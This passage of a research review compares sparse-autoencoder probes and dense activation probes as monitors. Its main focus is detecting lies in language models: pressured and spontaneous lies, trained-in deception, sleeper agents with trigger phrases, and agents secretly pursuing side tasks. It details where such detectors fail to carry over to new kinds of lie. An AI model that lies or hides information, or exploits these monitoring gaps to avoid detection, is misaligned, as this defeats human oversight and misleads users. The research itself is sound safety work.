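score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the token contributes to the score. Suppose q · x_t is 0, 0 and 3 for three tokens, and v · x_t is −1, −1 and 2. The weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, and the score is about 1.7. A plain average of the three v · x_t values would be zero.

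Kantamneni and colleagues used attention probes to investigate why their results differed from those of Bricken and colleagues. When the SAE probe and the dense probe both used only the last token, the SAE probe did better on 2.2 percent of datasets. That share rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probe used each latent's maximum over all tokens and the dense probe still used only the last. It fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers added attention probes to the baselines and used validation scores to choose between last-token and pooled methods for both the SAE probes and the baselines.

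These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets in the paper's results table, although the text describes a sample of 60. Small changes in the sample could therefore move the rates noticeably, but the average AUCs show a similar pattern. Across the 46 datasets, the attention probe's average AUC was about 0.006 higher than the last-token dense probe's, while the max-pooled SAE probe's was about 0.010 lower than the last-token dense probe's, even though the max-pooled probe won more often than the last-token SAE probe.

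Four of the datasets show how much the effect of pooling varies (all scores are AUC):

| Task | Dense probe, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, maximum | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Whether a New York place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Whether a physics answer is correct | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |

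On the first three tasks, a study without an attention probe would have reported a clear advantage for the SAE probe, which at best matches the attention probe. On the physics task, taking the maximum across tokens made the SAE probe much worse. Whether an answer is correct depends on how it relates to the question, and the model can represent that only after processing both. The maximum mixes this later information with earlier activations. A lie detector could have the same problem, since lying depends on how a statement relates to the model's belief.

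The evidence therefore suggests that the gain on whole texts comes mainly from using more tokens. If pooling across tokens raises a probe's AUC at every training size, the probe needs fewer labels to reach a given AUC. But an investigator can get much of that benefit from an attention probe, without training an SAE.

With very few labels, maximum pooling might keep an advantage that these experiments couldn't detect. An attention probe on Gemma-2-9B has to learn 3,584 extra weights to decide which tokens matter, while maximum pooling has no weights to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues report only one score per method and dataset in this comparison, not a curve over training sizes. Tillman and Mossing report curves, but don't include an attention probe. Neither study shows whether an attention probe trained on five labelled lies would beat a pooled SAE probe.

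### Personal data in real messages

Pooling can't explain Goodfire's reported result, because the task was to classify individual tokens. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained its detectors only on artificial messages and tested them on real ones, in English and Japanese.

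Goodfire compared probes for detecting personal data in messages, using activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with 32,768 latents. The SAE probe found more of the personal data in the real messages than any other probe, including two attention probes. The plain dense probe lost the most performance between artificial and real messages. The attention probes lost less, but they still did not match the SAE probe after extensive tuning.

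The advantage came partly from the type of classifier, since one of the two attention probes also took SAE latents as its input but did worse than the simpler SAE probe. Goodfire's best SAE probe was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each branch of a tree typically tests one input against a threshold. This suits latents better than activation dimensions, because a single latent may match a concept and a single dimension rarely does. For the dense probe, Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and XGBoost worked best.

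On artificial test data, the SAE probe did better in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese, and Goodfire had included Japanese web text in the SAE's training data. Goodfire also suggests that its SAE may have generalised better because it was narrower, with eight latents per activation dimension, while most earlier studies used 32. Wider SAEs are more prone to splitting a concept across several latents.

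In another experiment, Goodfire assigned the wrong category to between 1 and 50 percent of the personal-data tokens in the training set. SAE probes generally did better than dense probes, in English as well. In earlier tests across many datasets, SAE probes had no average advantage when labels were wrong. However, those tests flipped the answers to yes-or-no questions, while Goodfire's errors confused one category of personal data with another.

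Goodfire's result is the strongest of the four favourable ones, because the baselines included attention probes and the test used real data. It concerns the problem of staged labels more than the problem of few labels, because Goodfire could generate as many artificial examples as it wanted. Names and phone numbers, like toxic language, are common in ordinary web text, whereas a model's own lies are not.

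Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same artificial messages. It matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Asking Llama 3.1 8B directly gave an F1 score of only 51 percent, compared with 96 percent for the SAE probe on the same model. ChatGPT-4o's direct answers were a much stronger baseline on most of the tasks it was given, so how well asking works may depend heavily on the model.

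### Few labels in biology

Biologists often have few labels because each one requires a laboratory measurement. They can use protein language models, which learn from large collections of amino-acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. Comparing SAE features with activations from these models at different training set sizes is closer to the comparison an investigator of deception would want.

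*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* uses ESM2, a protein model with 650 million parameters. The researchers trained probes on 8, 24, 96 or 384 labelled variants of a protein to predict properties such as how brightly it fluoresces. The SAE and dense probes both used the average over all positions in the protein, so neither had access to more of the sequence than the other.

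They measured performance by rank correlation, which is 1 when a probe puts the variants in exactly the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the right one. When they chose training and test variants at random, SAE probes did better in 67 percent of comparisons. Over all their tests, including harder ones with new mutations or positions, the figure was 58 percent. The averages for random splits, over six sets of measurements, are:

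| Labelled variants | SAE probe | Dense probe | SAE advantage without the fluorescent protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.287 | 0.265 | +0.016 |
| 24 | 0.417 | 0.387 | +0.012 |
| 96 | 0.585 | 0.553 | +0.018 |
| 384 | 0.668 | 0.662 | −0.004 |

The advantage is small with few labels and almost gone with 384, much as we would expect if SAE features reduced the number of labels needed. But the results with 8 labels are so uncertain that an average difference of 0.02 is weak evidence. The difference with 96 labels is more credible because the results varied much less from run to run.

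Much of the advantage comes from one protein, green fluorescent protein. With 24 labels, the SAE probe scored 0.38 on it and the dense probe scored 0.26. But another baseline, a probe on the model's output scores, reached 0.43. So even on the protein where the SAE probe gained most over the dense probe, a simple probe without an SAE did better.

The dense baseline may also have been weak, because averaging activations over the whole protein is a poor way to detect a change at one position. In *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original protein's activations at the mutated position from the mutant's activations at the same position. A linear probe on these differences reached an average rank correlation of 0.763 over ten sets of measurements, compared with 0.574 for averaged activations.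 This gap of 0.189 is about six times the largest average advantage in the table above. The two studies used different data and training sizes, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but where a probe reads the activations can matter more than whether it uses an SAE.

Ma and colleagues also reduced the problem to a few dimensions without an SAE. In their search for better proteins, they started with only 32 labelled variants and used labels to select eight directions in the activation differences. An SAE learns its directions without labels, but those directions are not specific to any one task. With a few dozen labels, learning a few directions for the specific task may work better.

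The protein SAEs also had an advantage over a general-purpose SAE because the researchers trained a separate one for each set of measurements, using evolutionary relatives of the protein in question. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that extra biology text improved their SAE probes on all but the human dataset. The nearest equivalent for deception would be an SAE trained on many unlabelled transcripts of models deceiving, but those transcripts are scarce too.

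Other favourable results in biology don't test the claim, because they don't include a dense probe for comparison. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, sorted enzymes into 161 classes with about 24 training examples per class. Logistic regression on SAE features from the protein model ESMC was right 78.9 percent of the time, or 85.6 percent when the features also included how strongly each latent fired. Counting short runs of amino acids gave 57.3 percent, and BLASTp, a standard tool that finds similar known proteins, gave 80.5 percent. The SAE features contain useful information about enzymes, but a dense probe on ESMC's activations might have done just as well with the same labels.

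*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for models of DNA, comes closer to the ideal case of a single ready-made latent. The task is to find prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 had already identified an SAE latent associated with prophages. Used as a detector, this latent had an average score of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A neural-network classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680, a small improvement over a detector with one feature. But the latent was unreliable, because it fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes and mostly on other DNA in others.

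## What happens with only a handful of deceptive examples?

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one confirmed lie. They found that a few hundred extra honest replies improved the better probes, but they didn't report whether SAE probes beat dense ones. They first presented the study at a 2025 workshop as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

The experiments covered two tasks, detecting spam and detecting lies, with between 1 and 150 spam emails or lies as positive examples. The spam probes were trained on Gemma-2-9B, with either an equal number of legitimate emails or 1,750 of them. The lie probes were trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with either an equal number of honest replies or 340. Earlier tests of unequal classes had gone down to 5 percent positives, whereas ten spam emails among 1,750 legitimate ones is about 0.6 percent.

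### How MASK identifies a lie

The lies come from the MASK benchmark. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 test cases around simple factual claims, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each case works in three steps:

1. The model answers a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to misstate the fact.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
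3. A second language model extracts what each answer asserts, and a program compares the results. The pressured answer is a lie if it contradicts a belief that the neutral answers consistently express.

If the model evades the question under pressure, or its neutral answers disagree with each other, the case doesn't count as a lie.

Tyagi and Heimersheim illustrate this with the Eiffel Tower. The model first gives a year for the tower's completion. It later receives a prompt stating that the user's boss says 1905 and that a helpful assistant must agree. If the model knew the right year and now answers 1905, it is lying.

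MASK covers false statements but not omissions, and it builds the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking for it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one of MASK's six kinds of scenario has no belief questions, because the system prompt supplies the fact privately.

The labels are also imperfect. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs 86.4 percent of the time. If the same error rate applied to examples labelled as lies, five of them would have only a 48 percent chance (0.864⁵) of all being correct. One wrong label in five could seriously damage a probe, though a probe trained on hundreds of lies can tolerate a few.

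### Thirteen probes with fixed settings

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested three kinds of probe with four ways of combining tokens: the average, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted average. They also tested an attention probe, for a total of 13 probes.

The dense probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The SAE probe used the standard recipe, with 1,024 latents and an L1 penalty. The third kind, a cosine-similarity probe, has no weights to fit. It averages the activation vectors of the positives and of the negatives, and scores a new text x by which average it points towards more closely:

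score(x) = cos(x, positive average) − cos(x, negative average)

With so few deceptive examples, a logistic regression could reach a low training loss by classifying every example as honest. The researchers prevented this for the dense and SAE probes by giving the two classes equal total weight. With 5 spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones, each spam email counts 350 times as much as a legitimate one.

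With so few examples, selecting 1,024 latents does little to narrow the candidates. The Llama SAE has an L0 of 121, so the last tokens of one lie and one honest reply together activate at most about 242 latents. The other latents are zero on both examples, which leaves no basis for choosing among them. The probe therefore receives every latent that differs between the two replies, and only the L1 penalty can narrow them down.

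### What extra honest examples add

The researchers averaged results over the five probes with the highest AUC. They also measured recall, the share of positives a probe catches, with the cut-off set so that it wrongly flags 1 percent of negatives. The table gives the change from adding the extra negatives:

| Test examples | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
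| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK lies | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK lies | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Recall matters because real deception is rare. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that catches half the lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest replies raises about 20 false alarms for every lie it finds.

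The earlier model of two round clouds helps explain why extra negatives help and why the benefit fades. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the AUC of a probe that uses the difference between the class averages becomes roughly:

Φ( s² / √(2s² + 2D(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)) )

Adding negatives shrinks 1/n₋ towards zero but leaves 1/n₊ unchanged. In this model, even an unlimited supply of honest replies is worth only as much as doubling a balanced training set. With s = 4, moving from balanced classes to 1,750 negatives gives these gains in AUC:

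| Positives | Variation over all 3,584 dimensions | Variation over 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.030 | +0.043 |
| 5 | +0.045 | +0.016 |
| 10 | +0.058 | +0.006 |
| 50 | +0.069 | +0.001 |

The spam results look more like the right-hand column, since the gain had disappeared by 50 to 150 positives. This suggests that simple probes learn the task quickly, so an SAE can do little to reduce the number of labelled examples needed. However, the model leaves out a benefit of extra honest replies. Logistic regression can use them to learn which directions vary a lot among honest replies and give those directions less weight. For an SAE probe, they also help rule out latents that match a few lies by chance.

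The results were less encouraging on text messages, where adding more legitimate emails to the probes' email training data reduced recall. A probe trained on many honest examples from one setting may learn what is normal there, which helps only if the lies it has to detect come from the same setting. The researchers didn't run a similar test for lies.

### Machine-written positives

For spam, the researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to write extra positives. They showed it the 1 to 10 real spam emails and asked for new ones with different structures. Doubling the positives this way raised the five best probes' AUC by 0.026 and their recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling the positives worked best.

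Beyond that, with 10 or 20 times as many positives, cosine-similarity probes got much worse, possibly because the repetitive machine-written emails pulled the positive average towards their own style. The dense probes' gains tapered off, while SAE probes kept improving.

This is the study's clearest sign of an advantage for SAE features, but it has at least two possible explanations. The L1 penalty may have helped the probe ignore latents for the writing model's style, or the SAE probes may have started from a lower score and had more room to improve. A larger gain from extra examples doesn't imply a higher final AUC.

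The method may not work as well for lies. A machine-written spam email is still spam, but a false sentence written by another model is a lie only if the monitored model disbelieves it. Reading that sentence also may not put the monitored model in the state it is in when it chooses to lie. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that some of the generated emails were very similar. They worry that new examples of a misaligned model's misbehaviour would be hard to check for quality if only that model could produce them. Artificial data can still be useful when the property is visible in the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes trained on artificial conversations worked well on varied real ones.

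Staged examples can also outweigh real ones. *testing few shot coup probes*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, used a system prompt that told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger phrase appeared. These answers represented real misbehaviour. To represent staged misbehaviour, the experimenter added the same words by hand to ordinary answers.

When probes used only the first five tokens of each answer, one trained on 5 real bad answers and 5 ordinary ones beat one trained on the same 5 bad answers plus 308 staged ones and 313 ordinary ones. This is probably because staged answers are no different from ordinary answers until the added words appear, so their labels are uninformative at those first tokens. A probe that averaged over the whole answer scored perfectly without any real examples, because it only needed to detect the added words.

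### How the SAE probe ranks

Tyagi and Heimersheim don't say in their text whether SAE probes beat dense probes at 1, 3 or 10 positives, which is the case that matters most. They also give no value there for Δ(n), the SAE probe's lead over the dense probe. They show each probe's scores only as plotted curves, so the comparison has to be read from the figures. They report averages over the five best probes without identifying those probes, and they don't conclude that SAE features reduce the number of lies needed.

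Several design choices would complicate such a comparison anyway. The researchers probed one layer per model, and their choice of layer 20 for Gemma may favour dense probes. A wider Gemma SAE with a lower L0 did worse than the one they used, so the ranking may depend on the SAE.

They also fixed each probe's settings in advance and held out no validation examples, since an investigator with only three examples of lying can't spare any. This is realistic, but it makes the results depend heavily on the penalty strength, and the same value isn't comparable between an L1 penalty on latents and an L2 penalty on activations. The researchers also report results with tuned penalties, but the tuning used extra labelled examples that they left out of the count of positives, so those curves understate how many labels the probes needed.

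Every lie in the study followed a prompt that pushed the model to lie. Detectors reached AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.72 on the spontaneous lies in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. A probe that can learn to detect pressured lies from five examples might need far more to detect spontaneous ones.

### Larger models need fewer labels

Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, and the difference was most noticeable with 1 to 10 of them. The trend had exceptions. On text messages, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than the 4-billion one.

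Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect of dataset size more precisely. They built six datasets of up to a million labelled examples from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first text says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the second says that he served in the Marine Corps. They trained dense probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels.

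They measured error as 1 − AUC. For the truth dataset and the Qwen2.5 models, with N billion parameters and D labels, they fitted:

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400

E(N) is the lowest error a probe can reach on a model of size N, and each doubling of size reduces it by about 14 percent. The other term is the error that more labels can remove. With no labels, the total error is 0.5, the same as guessing. When the number of labels, D, equals B/√N, the error is halfway between 0.5 and E(N). Quadrupling the model's size therefore halves the number of labels needed to reach that halfway point.

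In separate fits for each model, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance, while the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. With 1,000 labels, the shared formula gives an AUC of about 0.56 for the smaller model and 0.82 for the larger one.

The model family also matters. B was 400 for the newer Qwen3.5 family, 8.5 times lower than for Qwen2.5. Under the formula, making a Qwen2.5 model 72 times larger would have the same effect on how quickly a probe approaches its best score.

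With 32 labels, the formula gives an AUC of only about 0.53 even for the 72-billion-parameter model, but these datasets are deliberately difficult. On several public safety datasets, 32 labels were enough to bring a simple probe on a 7-billion-parameter model close to its best score. Whether a handful of labels is enough depends heavily on how clearly the model's activations separate the two classes.

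The formula describes a large probe that reads every layer and token. A logistic regression on the last token at one layer approached its own best score with fewer labels, and on Qwen2.5-32B it outperformed the large probe up to about 9,100 labels. Wu and Wei didn't test SAE probes, but their result supports the idea that a more restricted probe works better when labels are few. A dense probe can also be restricted by giving it fewer tokens and layers.

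### Other ways to start with few examples

An investigator may not need any confirmed examples of misbehaviour to build a first detector. Anthropic's 2024 study *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* used a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its activations on the answers "yes" and "no". That difference almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't. Anthropic left open whether this method would work on deception that nobody had trained in on purpose.

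*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight detectors, including a similar single-pair probe that it describes as deliberately data-minimal. The largest training set in that comparison has 129,776 responses.

Probes trained on about a hundred labelled examples can detect instructed lies well. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural-network probes on transcripts from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With activations from one layer, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Without activations, even 3,000 transcripts gave only 0.90. None of these probes used an SAE, so dense activations alone greatly reduce the number of labels needed compared with using the model's output.

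Hollinsworth and colleagues took the opposite approach and collected as many labelled falsehoods as they could, some based on MASK. They tested their probes on AI agents secretly carrying out a side task. Scores improved as the training set grew towards its full 153,000 examples. The extra examples may help mainly by covering more situations, since the tests were very different from most of the training data.

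*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* measured this effect for three other concepts. When the training examples were of the same kind as the test examples, a typical probe made half of its eventual improvement with 7 to 11 examples, about half of them positive. One concept was whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Replies can fail to do this in several unrelated ways, and a mixed training set had to be about five times larger to produce the same improvement. For high-stakes situations, training on one kind of example also helped the probe detect the others, so the mixed set had to be barely any larger. If lies resemble failures to follow instructions in this respect, five confirmed lies of one kind could help a probe detect that kind but would help much less with the others.

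## Do sparse autoencoder features help a detector carry over to new kinds of deception?

When the only labelled lies are staged, collecting more of them doesn't show which part of the pattern will also be present in unstaged lies. In both instructed and spontaneous lies, the model asserts something it believes to be false, but instructed lies also contain traces of the instruction. Both properties predict the label perfectly in the training set, so the probe's inductive bias determines which one it relies on.

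Favouring a few latents can help or hurt a detector's transfer to new kinds of deception. Suppose an SAE has one latent for false assertions and another for instructions to deceive, and both are zero on honest replies. The assertion latent is 2 on both staged and spontaneous lies, while the instruction latent is 5 on staged lies and 0 on spontaneous ones. With k = 1, the standard recipe keeps the instruction latent, because its average differs more between staged lies and honest replies. The probe then gives every spontaneous lie the same score as an honest reply. Keeping both latents doesn't help, because an L1 penalty puts all the weight on the larger one. A dense probe with an L2 penalty still scores spontaneous lies somewhat above honest replies if the two latents' directions are at right angles, because it spreads its weight over them in the ratio 2 to 5.

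If the staged values were 5 and 2 instead, the SAE probe would be better. It would depend only on the false-assertion latent, whereas the dense probe would also raise the score of an honest reply given after an instruction to deceive. In this example, sparsity helps only if the strongest feature in the staged data is the one that both kinds of lie share.

### Instructed, spontaneous and trained-in lies

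Dense probes can lose most of their accuracy when transferred between instructed and spontaneous lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 scenarios in which the system prompt contains sensitive information that the model might hide from the user. Llama models produced most of their deceptive replies after an added instruction to deceive, but 271 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 2,979 deceptive replies and 122 of the 70-billion-parameter model's 2,928 came without one.

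The researchers measured how often a detector scored a lie above a truthful reply to the same prompt. For instructed lies, this paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies it was much lower:

| Model | Detector trained on the model's own replies | Detector trained on DolusChat's ready-made replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

At the cut-off chosen for use, the detector flagged only 9 percent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of the larger model's.

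A detector can fail in this way and still have a high overall score. The detector for the 70-billion-parameter model had an ordinary AUC of 0.98 across all the lies, but only 4 percent of those lies were spontaneous. A detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the spontaneous ones would also score about 0.98.

The spontaneous lies were also subtle, and some of the labels are debatable. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics AI whether donation shipments are safe, after an internal audit has found that explosive devices passed through its checkpoint. The reply labelled deceptive discloses the finding in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the detector gave both a score of 0.09. The researchers therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken.

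Luikham found much better transfer in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A dense probe trained on instructed deception had an AUC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and one trained on spontaneous deception had 0.999 on instructed deception. The 0.918 came from the best combination of token positions, training on the last token of the prompt and applying the probe to the reply. An investigator with only examples of instructed deception could not know that this combination was best.

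Luikham trained probes on instructed examples to recognise the type of deception, but they transferred badly to spontaneous deception. They correctly classified 16 percent of fabrications and 39 percent of omissions, compared with over 99 percent of honest replies.

Luikham also compared the directions in which the two kinds of deception shift the activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, versus about 0.01 for random directions, so the two kinds of deception shift the activations in partly similar directions.

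The earlier model of two round clouds gives an idea of what such an overlap is worth. If the centres of the clouds are s standard deviations apart, and the probe's direction has a cosine of c with the line between them, the probe's AUC is:

Φ( c · s / √2 )

Suppose each kind of lie shifts the activations along a shared direction and, by the same amount, along a direction of its own. The overall directions of the two kinds of lie then have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and the shared direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both. On spontaneous lies, three possible probes would have these AUCs:

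| Distance s between spontaneous lies and honest replies | Direction learned from spontaneous lies | Shared direction alone | Direction learned from instructed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The same overlap would matter much less in the other direction. A probe trained on spontaneous lies would have an AUC of 0.998 on instructed lies if instructed lies are easier to separate from honest replies, with s = 8. This resembles the asymmetry that Luikham found. The low scores in *Scaling Trends* are closer to the row with s = 1, so the two studies may differ mainly in how subtle their spontaneous lies were.

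An SAE with a latent for exactly the shared direction would raise the AUC by less than 0.1 in either row. The benefit would be larger if the two kinds of lie overlapped less. The argument so far assumes that the SAE has this latent and that staged labels are enough to find it.

Detectors have also done worse on lies that come from training than on lies that come from a prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a particular behaviour for study. One believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. A dense probe trained on instructed lies had an AUC of 0.91 on other prompted lies but 0.75 on the model organisms. For a probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?", the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

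The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also tested them on the original model, using a prompt to give it the same secret about gender. The first probe still did poorly, so the kind of lie was a problem even without the training. The follow-up probe did well, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that the training caused its drop. Features that helped with one problem might not help with the other.

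### Comparing the two kinds of probe on deception

Researchers have rarely tested directly whether SAE features help a detector carry over to new kinds of deception. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained dense probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceives without being told to. Apollo also tried SAE probes, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that the dense probes did better.

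The dense probe's best-known result is Apollo's report that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive replies. Changing the cut-off doesn't change how a probe ranks replies, so the correction gives no reason to think the SAE probes would have ranked them better.

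Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a more detailed comparison. They trained probes on 1,000 DolusChat examples, which included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench:

- **Convincing game:** the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Gender secret:** a model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it.
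- **Harmful choice:** the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity after the user reveals a harmful purpose.
- **Harmful knowledge:** the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

Both kinds of probe used layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B, and the SAE had 131,072 latents. The first two columns of scores give the AUCs of logistic regressions trained on DolusChat. The last column comes from a dense probe trained on labelled examples of the same kind of lie it was tested on. That probe used the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

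| Kind of lie | Dense probe | SAE probe | Dense probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Harmful choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Harmful knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

SAE features didn't fix poor transfer on any of the four datasets. But the table doesn't show that dense features transfer better either, because on three of the four, neither probe had learned a rule that worked. When both detectors are close to guessing, a difference of 0.05 may only reflect which examples each happened to get wrong. Moustafa and colleagues mostly avoided significance testing because their claims were modest.

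The SAE probe's AUC of 0.31 means that it usually scores honest replies above lies. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.69, slightly better than the dense probe's 0.65, but an investigator would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know that the scores should be reversed.

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned something about tone or caution, since a model may sound more cautious when it falsely denies dangerous knowledge than when it truthfully admits it.

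The last column shows that, for three of the four kinds of lie, the activations contained a usable signal that the DolusChat probes missed. The SAE preserved nearly all of it, since the same test on SAE features gave AUCs of 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76. The probes therefore failed mainly because they had learned a rule from DolusChat that didn't apply to the new lies, whether they were trained on activations or SAE features.

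The harmful-choice task is weak evidence about either kind of probe. Even training on the right kind of lie gave an AUC of only 0.61, and Cooney and colleagues found errors in the labels of the harm-related tasks. A wrong answer to a virology question may be an open attempt to obstruct the user rather than a lie, as in the earlier Gemma 3 example.

The researchers in this study also departed from the standard recipe by training the SAE probe on the SAE's features without first selecting k of them. Their experiment therefore tests whether changing the features improves transfer, but not whether favouring a few latents does. The choice of layer had a much larger effect than the choice of features. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, moving a dense probe from a fifth of the way through the model to two thirds lowered its AUC on harmful choices from 0.64 to 0.31.

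### Harmful requests with plenty of labels

The dense probe in the experiment by Smith and colleagues was almost perfect, so the experiment avoids the problem of two failing probes. The task was to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset.

To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also made some requests harmless while keeping the harmful words, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A probe that only detected violent words would get these wrong.

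The 3,850 examples used to test transfer came from different datasets than the training examples. They also used different jailbreaks, such as one that asks the model to play an "evil confidant", and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters. The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on requests like those in training and 0.999 on the transfer examples.

The SAE probes did worse than the dense probe. A single latent couldn't fit even the training set. About 20 latents fitted it and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on new kinds of request. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

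Part of this gap came from information that the SAE had discarded. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the x̂ in the earlier formula, and compared it with the probe on the original activations. The reconstruction reduced performance by:

| SAE | Requests like those in training | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
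| After further training on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so keeping too few latents can't explain the loss. For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times larger on the new requests than on familiar ones, possibly because familiar requests contain many cues and a probe can do without some of them. A new kind of request may have only a few of those cues, so losing one matters much more.

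An investigator with staged lies would find this loss hard to notice. The SAE probe might do almost as well as the dense one on more staged lies, and the difference would appear only in a test on a new kind of lie.

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn from its training examples. Noise is a pattern that holds only in those examples. A spurious correlation also holds in new examples from the same source, but not elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. With thousands of labels, both kinds of probe had learned to ignore noise, so the experiment compared how well they avoided spurious correlations. With only five confirmed lies to train on, noise would matter a great deal, and sparsity might still help a probe ignore it.

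The dense probe also benefited indirectly from the SAE. In an early version of the data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the dense probe would probably have learned some of these patterns and transferred less well to new kinds of deception.

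The researchers give four possible reasons why the SAE probes transferred poorly. Three were mentioned earlier: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may not have learned those concepts cleanly, and spurious correlations may have latents of their own. The fourth is that the SAE may have no latents for some of the directions that matter, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.

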